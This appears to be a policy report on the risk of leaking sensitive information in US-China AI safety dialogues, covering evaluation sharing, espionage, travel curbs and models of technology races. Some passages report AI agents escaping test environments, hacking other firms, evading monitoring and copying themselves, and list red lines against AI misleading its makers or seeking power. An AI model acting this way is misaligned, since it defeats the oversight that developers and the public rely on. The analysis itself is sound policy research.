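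Researchers disagree about how much RLHF contributed to progress in AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it mattered little to profits at the time, because simpler methods worked nearly as well. A commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of research spending.

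A general explanation of RLHF would reveal no secrets at a dialogue today. The paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite to illustrate RLHF's capability externality came from Peking University. Unpublished details could still leak, such as which kinds of feedback turned out to be worth paying for.

Guest and Williams recommend safety research with smaller externalities. One area is multi-agent safety, which aims to prevent accidents when AI systems interact. Automated trading programs caused something like this in the 2010 "flash crash". Another is power aversion, which means keeping an AI from gathering money and influence unasked. If anything, this makes the AI less capable. They also suggest anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour without improving performance. A participant who explains how such a method works on a particular model may still reveal something about that model. Guest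 and Williams admit that many technical insights about safety will contribute at least a little to proliferation.

Filters against misuse rarely make a model more useful, but they raise a different problem. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a good method for blocking bomb recipes might also be used there to block political dissent.

*Safetywashing* (2024) offers some evidence on which kinds of safety work go together with capability. It compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found that around half of the tests were closely tied to it. Scores for truthfulness and alignment tended to rise with ability, while scores for bias and for calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were much less closely related to it. The results show that stronger models do better on certain tests, but they don't establish that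 explaining a safety technique would make a rival's model stronger.

### Testing for weapons and testing for escape

Developers test for two kinds of dangerous abilities. Offensive abilities include helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Evasive abilities would help an AI escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server that its developer doesn't run. Guest and Williams think rivals can share more about tests for evasive abilities than about tests for offensive ones.

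Their reason is that anyone who explains how to test a model well for weapons abilities also explains how to get weapons help from it. When a model fails to explain how to make a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have asked badly. To find out, testers try better prompts, extra training and added software tools until they are fairly sure they have seen the best the model can do. A country may even benefit if a rival doesn't know how dangerous the rival's own models are, because the rival can't easily plan around abilities it hasn't measured. Guest and Williams find it harder to imagine a country using an AI's ability to escape everyone's control as a weapon against a particular enemy.

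Some Chinese scientists appear to accept a similar limit. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Its contributors agreed that a country might want to warn others if it discovered that a new system posed a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

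The distinction between offensive and evasive abilities was probably clearer in 2024 than it is now. Guest and Williams already worried that work by METR, which tests AI models, on whether an AI could copy itself and survive unaided might help people build better AI agents for any purpose. By September 2026, Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* listed recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. An agent that can evade monitoring and install itself on someone else's server would interest a cyber command as well as a safety researcher. Discussing how to test for these abilities still looks safer than discussing tests for bioweapons, but convenors shouldn't treat it as harmless.

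### Four risks of working together

Joint research can involve sharing code or equipment as well as talking. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of any proposed project. It might advance the frontier of dangerous AI for everyone, or help a rival more than it helps oneself. It might also expose other sensitive information, such as how a country protects its power grid, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They rate four areas of work against these risks.

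| Area of work | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

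Verification means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. The partners can restrict the check to facts they all already know about. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, took a similar approach by limiting aircraft to certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The risk rises if inspectors enter a data centre, where they might see how its security works. A partner could also build in a hidden way to fake compliance, though publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

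Protocols are the safest topic because they record what everyone already knows. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, for example, or on a general standard for protecting model weights, while each company keeps its own defences secret. Bucknall and colleagues see the main danger as political, since countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own firms.

The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what is shared. Sharing software for running safety tests, such as Britain's Inspect, reveals very little. Sharing a computing cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to build something harmful, although the other partners would be more likely to notice than if the work happened elsewhere.

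Evaluations carry more risk because they use methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a language model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks. Someone could pass on a tip like that in seconds, and it works on any subject. The researchers see much less danger in studying whether models produce false or biased content, or whether a model saw the test questions in training.

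No rating in the table goes above moderate, and some are probably too high for a two-day dialogue, since nobody can hide a back door in a conversation. The ratings also reflect the judgement of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese participants would consider safe to share. The United States has judged what is safe to share before, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for nuclear weapon locks.

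### Where Carnegie would draw the line

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes limits on what the official talks should cover about testing. Singer thinks the two governments should discuss how best to organise red teams, but shouldn't explain how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data or share the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. This closely matches the earlier work, but the agreement is weaker evidence because Singer is also one of Bucknall's co-authors.

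Singer also wants the US government to work closely with AI developers so that officials don't reveal intellectual property or security information by accident. This is sensible because a diplomat may not recognise a trade secret. It would be safer for the company to review the agenda beforehand than to send an engineer, who would know the information that needs protecting.

MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal goes further. It would have the governments exchange methods for aligning AI systems, containing them and hardening them against attack. Sharing hardening methods looks risky by Guest and Williams's test, since details of a defence can help an attacker. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude some subjects, including export controls and Chinese access to American models, but mainly because those subjects would turn a technical exchange into a negotiation.

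### Redrawing a session on biological risk

Suppose two convenors plan a two-hour session on testing AI models for biological risk. The first 20 minutes cover what each side's latest models can do. Testers then spend 40 minutes comparing how they get the strongest answers out of a model and another 40 discussing the attack scenarios and question sets they use. They spend the final 20 minutes on a plan for testing each other's models.

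The session is unlikely to advance the frontier much. Tests measure abilities without improving them, although developers sometimes start training towards a hard set of questions once they have it. The 40 minutes on how to get the strongest answers are riskier, because whichever side is behind would gain more and could use the tips that evening. The attack scenarios could expose other sensitive information. A good scenario identifies the step where an amateur would get stuck and AI help would matter most, and that knowledge may come from a government's biodefence work. Mutual testing would give each side access to the other's models and some chance to tamper with or misuse them, though discussing the idea does no such harm.

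The opening 20 minutes are a clear case of unintended capabilities disclosure but don't fit any of Bucknall's four risks well, so a convenor also needs Guest and Williams's check.

AI companies have already sorted much of this material for a different purpose. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, separates what developers can tell the public from what they should share only with trusted experts or keep private. Research questions, general methods, headline results and a study's limitations can usually be public. Full attack scenarios and details of how testers boosted a model's performance should go only to trusted experts, and specific weaknesses and training data should stay private. A rival's delegation is not a trusted network in this sense, so the convenors should share only material in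 the public tier.

| Time | First draft | Redrawn session |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | What our latest models can do | What two published test reports leave out |
| 40 minutes | How to get the strongest answers from a model | How to organise a red team and choose people to compare the model with |
| 40 minutes | Attack scenarios and question sets | What result should delay a release, and who decides |
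| 20 minutes | A plan to test each other's models | Whom to tell about a dangerous finding, and how quickly |

The convenors could use one report from an American company and one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the laboratory's risk tests have moved closer to those in the United States and Britain. Participants could mark both reports against STREAM, a public checklist for describing such tests. Experts from government, universities and AI companies helped to develop it, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The exercise would use documents that anyone can download, and would show each side what the other considers good evidence.

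Some risk would remain. In the discussion of delayed releases, a Chinese participant might ask whether any American company has had to delay one. The American should have an answer ready that would be the same whether or not one had, such as a refusal to discuss any release the company hasn't talked about publicly.

### What choosing topics can't do

Nobody in this debate has measured a leak. Guest and Williams, and Bucknall and colleagues, reason from how AI systems and tests work to what people might give away in a conversation. Their reasoning is mostly persuasive, but a convenor can't learn from it whether a risky session leaks something every time or once in ten years. Because the meetings are closed, it is hard for anyone else to find out.

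Guest and Williams also exclude espionage that becomes easier because someone attended a meeting, and say they would welcome research on it. The redrawn biology session would not reduce that risk, because it would still bring the same people to the same hotel. An agenda also doesn't stop participants from making their own requests, such as the request for Mythos in Singapore.

A more awkward objection is that the safest topics may be the least useful. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues to rate 12 topics for official talks by value and feasibility. The topics with the best combined ratings included weapons that AI could help people build, biosecurity controls on models, and the risk from terrorists and other non-state groups. These are close to the subjects that call for the most caution. The poll was tiny,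 and Kimmel found many participants through professional contacts. But the result is not surprising, because people want to talk about the dangers that frighten them.

Choosing topics on which the two countries already agree produces a less sensitive list. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found overlap on topics such as transparency to users and the reliability of AI systems. Participants could discuss these safely, but they might well not change anyone's mind.

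Guest and Williams acknowledge that several of their topics would be more productive if participants could use non-public information. They claim only that plenty of valuable topics remain even for a government that puts secrecy first, and they don't try to settle how much secrecy is worth giving up for a given benefit. Bucknall and colleagues likewise say their ratings are not a reason to avoid evaluations or infrastructure, and they did not set out to compare the benefits.

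The biology session suggests that this reply is largely right. A laboratory that has never run a proper red team would learn a lot from the redrawn version, and much of what the convenors removed would have been more useful for building dangerous systems than for preventing accidents. The real loss is the warning that someone has just seen a model do something alarming. A private expert has no authority to give that warning if a government or an employer wants it kept secret. Governments can decide to give it, and the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is a better place for such warnings than a Track II dinner.

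## The view that each side learns more than it gives away

Some former American officials think a delegation learns enough from two days of listening to justify going, even if the two sides never agree on anything. The delegation might let something slip, but on this view a country that stays home to protect its secrets understands its rival less well.

### What Americans say they gain

Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chow reports that in July 2026 Chu told an Asia Society audience in San Francisco that dialogue on AI was "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including how Chinese developers work and where they have succeeded or failed. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities,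 "much less how to exploit it".

Chu was speaking of talks between governments. Officials in those talks can compare what they hear with classified reporting and notice when a Chinese answer contradicts it. A professor might miss the contradiction, but is also more likely to hear something other than the official position.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, make a similar case for unofficial contact. The three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 and spoke at two conferences about loss of control over AI. They write that they "listened carefully" to how their counterparts approach the problem. Some of the most substantive conversations, they report, happened in hallways, over meals and in private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. They argue that staying away "does not make the risk smaller" and only leaves Americans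 absent while others build the frameworks.

That last loss is more of influence than of knowledge. In their account, they also write much more about what they explained than about what they learned, which was mainly that a basis for structured dialogue exists, though they probably wouldn't have put anything more interesting in a public blog post. Among other things, they explained a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of loss of control. A Chinese security officer would have had good reason to want them at dinner, since Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Elmgren used to work at OpenAI.

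Chinese participants describe the benefit in milder terms. CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) is a podcast with two scholars and an Alibaba researcher who have experience of Track II talks. One of its themes is that dialogue makes policy more predictable while the two countries compete. Knowing what the other side is likely to do is also a kind of intelligence, though a less adversarial one. If Beijing knows roughly how Washington would react to an AI accident, it has learned something useful that Washington probably wants it to know.

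### The same argument in Beijing

If Americans go to these talks to learn about China's failures and vulnerabilities, China has a reason not to send the people who know about them. A Chinese official could cite Chu's remarks to argue that engineers shouldn't travel.

Beijing was acting on this fear well before she spoke. When the Chinese authorities advised AI leaders in early 2025 to avoid the United States, they also worried that Washington might detain executives as bargaining chips, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). They had in mind Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at American request. GZERO Media (2025) described the advice as warnings from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai, with no formal ban.

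People who travelled anyway had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. That rule helps to protect secrets, but it is also a way to gather intelligence, because the reports together would show which Americans want to talk to Chinese AI companies and what they ask about.

The restrictions became much firmer in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes companies asking researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that China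 had limited the travel of academics and state-company executives for years, so the change was to include private companies. It was unclear whether the rule covered people based on their seniority or their type of work.

New exit rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the authorities can now stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking the rules on technology imports and exports, or for endangering China's "industrial or technological security". Citizens who break the law while abroad can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the offences were vague enough for Beijing to adjust them as it liked.

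Two weeks later Beijing extended the controls to families. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for a short trip abroad. The requirement is not a blanket ban, and it may not apply to the families of everyone whose own travel is restricted. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), summarising the same report, says Beijing plans to add more people over time. Apart from the published exit rules, nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources.

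The restrictions are imperfect evidence that Beijing fears conversation, because they are also meant to keep people from emigrating. They may do this poorly. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, and Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers might now leave earlier in their careers, before the rules apply to them.

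No report links the curbs to a cancelled dialogue, but they probably affect who can attend one. A Chinese professor of international relations may still be able to fly to Munich, while a DeepSeek engineer may not. An American who wants to hear from the engineer would then have to go to China.

### Warnings from the Ministry of State Security

The ministry uses its social media account to warn the public about foreign spies, and its warnings often mention scholarship. In March 2025 it said that foreign agencies were using surveys, academic exchanges and hobby groups as cover (Global Times, *Foreign espionage agencies conduct intelligence collection under guise of surveys*, 2025). An earlier post warned that foreign services look for chances to intimidate Chinese scholars who travel (Global Times, *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage*).

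In June 2026 the ministry turned its attention to technology exhibitions, where a good photograph of an aircraft's seams and rivets may show how well China makes stealth materials. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that scattered public details can reveal core secrets once somebody collects and analyses them. The Five Eyes services had made the same point about unclassified information four days earlier.

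The ministry's best example appeared later that month in Xinhua's *落入间谍陷阱的他，“自救”成功* (2026). A Chinese scientist whom the ministry calls Zhang had worked on a classified project as a doctoral student, then taken a research post at a foreign university. There he met a man who claimed to manage projects for an investment consultancy. The man bought Zhang dinners and gifts, arranged trips, praised his work and offered him well-paid consulting on academic questions in his field, and Zhang signed a contract. Once the consultancy learned that he would be joining a Chinese defence institute, it introduced a second contact, and the questions moved from general science to Zhang's old project. He answered some of them, partly because he felt indebted for the hospitality.

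Back in China, Zhang grew uneasy when the pair asked about the core component of a piece of equipment. He broke off contact and later told his employer. The ministry decided not to pursue him, citing a provision of the Counter-Espionage Law that allows leniency for people who confess.

The ministry is the only source for this story, and it publishes such stories to teach a lesson, so it may have adjusted the details to fit. But the method closely resembles the one that Western services attribute to China, including the flattering commission and the gradual change of subject. An American and a Chinese participant in the same dialogue may each have been warned about people like the other.

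These posts are about academic exchanges, consultancies and exhibitions rather than think-tank dialogues specifically, but a Chinese think-tank scholar would probably feel addressed by them too.

### Whether both sides can gain

The two sides cannot both learn more facts than they disclose, because every fact the Americans learn from a Chinese speaker is one the Chinese side has disclosed, and vice versa. The claim that each side learns more than it gives away makes sense only if a fact can be worth more to the listener than its secrecy was worth to the speaker's country.

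Each side can often learn more than it gives away. Suppose a Chinese participant explains which office in Beijing would answer the phone after an AI accident. The United States gains a good deal, while China loses nothing and probably benefits too. But if the participant revealed a weakness in the AI that runs a Chinese power grid, America's gain would roughly equal China's loss. Chu's remarks covered both kinds of knowledge, but only the first kind supports the view that both sides gain.

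Knowledge of how advanced a rival's AI is doesn't fit clearly into either kind. It might calm a government that had feared worse, or it might lead a government to speed up its own work. Two formal models of technology races give different results.

### A model in which knowing more is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed, randomly drawn capability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

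Enmity, another number in the model, represents how much the teams mind losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI first, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, because both take full care. The average risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's.

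A couple of individual races, worked out from the same formulas, show where the increase comes from.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

A team with a capability of 1.8 that knows nothing about its rival will probably win, so it can choose a care level of 0.9. If it learns that the rival is at 1.7, it has to allow for the rival dropping every precaution and scoring the full 1.7. To keep up, the stronger team must cut its own care to 0.1. In a second race, a team at 1.0 that had feared a strong rival is reassured to learn that it has almost no competition. Averaged over all pairs of teams, the harm from discovering a close rival outweighs the benefit of discovering a weak one.

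Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When teams care less about losing and skill matters little compared with taking risks, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge. But their main result depends on the strong assumption that the higher score always wins. Even a lead of a thousandth is enough, so two teams that know they are close will give up almost any amount of safety to get ahead.

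### A model in which it depends on luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up for a race between two states but add luck, so the state that performs better is more likely, but not certain, to win. How much more likely depends on a number, m, that they call decisiveness. By their formula, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20.

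In their simulation of two bitter rivals, luck matters less as m rises. Knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than not knowing when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. When luck matters a lot, a state gains very little by cutting corners, and two states that know they are level soon see that it isn't worth the danger. A state that can't see its rival's capabilities and suspects it is behind keeps taking risks for longer. As m becomes very large, luck disappears and the model gives the same results as the earlier one.

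Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957, the United States knew it had a close rival in space and sped up its own satellite programme. The Soviet lead in missiles, by contrast, was a bluff. Nikita Khrushchev said Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed in a large Soviet lead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when Washington discovered its mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

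The missile case fits the model less well than they suggest. The United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it learned it was far ahead. Domestic politics and plans already under way may have mattered more than the estimate of Soviet strength.

It is also hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, for instance, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That estimate now looks too long. More predictable progress would make the race more decisive and disclosure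 more dangerous. But AI companies keep overtaking one another without any of them winning permanently, which looks more like a race with low decisiveness (a low m).

### What the models leave out

In both models, a state can learn only how capable its rival is. Much of the discussion at a dialogue concerns other things, such as what the other government fears and what it would do in a crisis. The models assume that states know most of this from the start.

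Lower enmity makes the race safer in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations as one way to lower it, but note that secrecy can get in the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that mind a disaster less than others do, which they think may be true of autocracies. In their model, a democracy takes less care when racing such a state than when racing another democracy. This suggests that if American officials wrongly believe China's leaders are relaxed about losing control of AI, evidence that those leaders are frightened could make both countries more careful without anyone revealing what an AI model can do.

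The models also assume that the states' information is true. But a participant can exaggerate or be misinformed, and nobody in the dialogue can check. Khrushchev's boast, for example, did damage because it was false but believable.

IAPS adds that in both models, AI developers are coherent actors that maximise expected utility. This is a strong assumption about companies and an even stronger one about countries, so the later model offers only weak reassurance to those who favour openness.

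Governments might gain more from a deliberate trade than from whatever happens to come up in conversation. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some conditions, such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer because both states prefer it to a race. Private experts could sketch such a deal at a Track II meeting, but only their governments could agree to it.

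### When one side is more open

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that equal access benefits the two sides unequally when one society is open and the other closed. If six Americans and six Chinese spend two days in a room together, both sides get the same amount of time, but the Americans speak more freely. They can mostly say what they like and go home to their jobs. The Chinese may have needed permission to come and will probably have to account for whom they met. The people who know most about China's AI may not be there at all.

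Sceptics can point to an example from British universities. On 30 September 2026 MI5 warned that the China General Technology Research Institute was funding academic research, including work on AI, on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to its projects, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China rejected the alert. No dialogue was involved, but the case illustrates the difference in access that sceptics have in mind, because it is hard to imagine a British agency quietly paying 100 academics in China to work on its projects.

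The usual reply is that information about the more closed country is harder to get. Anyone in Beijing can follow American arguments about AI through congressional hearings, company reports, podcasts and newspaper leaks, so an American who explains the politics over dinner adds little. An American has far fewer ways to find out which Chinese ministry is winning an argument, or whether a senior official takes loss of control seriously, and an hour with a well-connected Chinese scholar may be one of the better ones. The scarce information is mostly about politics, since Chinese companies publish many of their models openly.

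This reply works well for politics but much less well for what American companies do keep secret, such as what their unreleased models can do and how they protect the weights. American openness about everything else doesn't make those facts easier for Beijing to get. If anything, it lets a Chinese analyst see which pieces are missing and ask about them. So the United States probably gains more from a conversation about how each government makes decisions, and China from one about what the newest American models can do.

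The reply also depends on Chinese participants saying things their government didn't script. The Americans can still learn from scripted answers what China's government wants them to believe, which is worth knowing, but they can't get the kind of visibility that Chu described. The travel controls may make scripted answers more common, because a scholar who needs approval for the next trip has good reason to be careful on this one.

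## What participants actually share

The public record of these dialogues consists mostly of policy positions, definitions and hypothetical accidents. No one has publicly reported a participant revealing unpublished technical detail about an AI system. But nearly all of the record comes from people who organise or attend the meetings, and they chose what to disclose.

### Memos, war games and a glossary

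In January 2025 several US and Chinese participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue described its first 11 rounds in a public webinar, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, said the two teams published nothing about it for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on its understanding of various topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones covered the ways AI systems fail. They gave each team evidence that the other understood those failures. A team that believed otherwise might decide that its rival would rush ahead regardless and that its own caution was pointless.

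The memos are probably the most technical papers the dialogue has produced, and they don't appear to be public. A memo on failures could repeat textbook examples or describe a fault in a real targeting system. Meserole says each team explained how it thought AI works, which suggests textbook examples.

The teams also played war games, many of which Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed. They began with short hypotheticals about AI-made disinformation, AI in nuclear crises, and accidents with AI-enabled weapons. Later, when they met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team, trying to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI error. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had the accident.

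Players still reveal how they think. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between their proposals revealed what each side feared most. A player's choices also show how that person thinks a government should react, which the other side may find worth reporting home if the player used to run policy at the Pentagon. The organisers intend players to reveal their thinking. Brookings says the teams met to learn how each side reaches decisions on using AI in national security. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who takes part in a different dialogue, told NPR that such talks provide "a sort of road map" of each side's views and likely reactions.

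The glossary disclosed much less. Its first six entries were weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that comparing terms such as "meaningful human control" showed where the two countries' ideas of risk differed. Xiao Qian said the teams were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

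The two teams also agreed on some principles. Brookings reports that both thought AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and keeping civilian harm proportionate. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima in November 2024. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that years of quiet dialogue had made the Lima agreement possible. The timing fits this claim but doesn't prove it. The American position was not secret, because the Pentagon had published it in 2022.

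Participants also compared forecasts. Ryan Hass said at the webinar that the Chinese team had seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas). Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao said Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely. This would have helped an American analyst judge how hard China was pursuing such a system, but only until Chinese companies began discussing the subject openly. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the heads of leading Chinese AI companies were doing so in public by September 2026.

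The most recent joint publication is a set of essays by two American and two Chinese members of the dialogue. The essays list well-known dangers. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan builds on remarks that Colin Kahl made at a recent round and proposes common safety guidelines, an emergency channel, and exchanges of information about people who try to misuse AI. These exchanges would include examples of the prompts that such people used and the answers they got. A prompt that defeated a company's safeguards would reveal a weakness in them to the other country, so carrying out this proposal would be much more sensitive than publishing it.

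### Accidents and error rates

A separate series of military dialogues has gone into more practical detail. Shanahan and an anonymous former senior US official described the series to DefenseScoop shortly before the May 2024 round, in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

According to the former official, the Chinese participants wanted to start with broad principles, and the Americans used case studies to show that principles weren't enough. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" hits a plane and kills the other country's pilot. The country responsible says an algorithm made the mistake. The official said nobody would believe this unless the country had already done a lot of work on safety standards and on making the technology transparent.

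The group then discussed testing standards and accident investigations. Neither government would let the other lead an investigation into its own forces, so participants tried to write rules for how a country finds the cause of an accident and makes sure it has fixed the problem before putting the weapon back into service. The rules were meant to give the other side some confidence.

Discussing acceptable error rates comes closer to military secrets than writing a glossary does, because a participant may want to mention the error rate of a real system. The only publicly known exchange on this point is hard to interpret. The former official recalled a Chinese official saying that a 75 per cent safety level would do, and then asking whether that would mean "One dead American?" The former official thought this might have been a joke. An analyst in Washington couldn't have learned much about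 Chinese weapons testing from the exchange.

The group planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next, where an honest answer about testing could reveal far more.

### Messages that governments send on purpose

Some of what Americans say at these meetings comes from their own government. Sarah Beran told NPR that the Biden administration floated ideas about how senior the officers should be and what they should discuss if military talks resumed. At their 2023 summit in California, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks.

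Telling the Chinese side something unpublished about American thinking is diplomacy rather than leakage if the US government authorized it. For example, the White House might ask an American professor to tell a Chinese colleague that Washington would settle for talks between junior officers. The same message would be a leak if the professor had heard it from a friend at the Pentagon and repeated it over lunch, and American negotiators might lose a bargaining position as a result.

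Both governments benefit from this ambiguity. R. David Edelman told Brookings that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of Track II, so they can adopt an idea or disown it. But the ambiguity also means that nobody outside the government concerned can reliably count the leaks. Even a participant may not know whether a former colleague meant a remark to be passed on or kept confidential.

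Officials can influence a meeting without dictating what participants say. The Americans who went to Thailand met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The first meeting could have helped prevent leaks if the officials explained what to avoid, but DefenseScoop doesn't report whether they did.

The former official assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans, and didn't mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that it would reach Beijing faster through Chinese intelligence. This reasoning suits the formal session, where the Americans can decide in advance what to say, but it works less well at dinner, where the collector can ask about things the Americans hadn't planned to discuss.

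Chinese participants also bring messages. The request for Anthropic's Mythos model in Singapore was probably one, if US officials were right that Beijing had approved it. Shanahan told NPR that the tone had recently changed, and that Chinese participants now say, in effect, "we know we're not at parity in some of these areas". This describes China's capabilities, but a government hoping to slow Americans down might also want them to hear it.

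### What the scientists have signed

The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have met five times and issued a public statement each time.

The first statement, from a meeting near Oxford in 2023, was a general call for coordinated research and regulation. The second, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came from Beijing and listed five things no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. The statement asks governments to register AI models above certain levels of computing power or capability but doesn't specify those levels.

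IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, 2024) would require developers of the most capable models to present a safety case, which it defines as a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. It also calls for research into ways of checking developers' claims, possibly through mechanisms built into AI chips. It doesn't include an example of a safety case or a chip design.

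The Shanghai statement of July 2025 drew on evidence that some existing AI systems can undermine their creators' control and tend to do so. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had mostly treated such dangers as lying in the future. (Concordia AI works on AI safety in China, and its chief executive signed the statement.)

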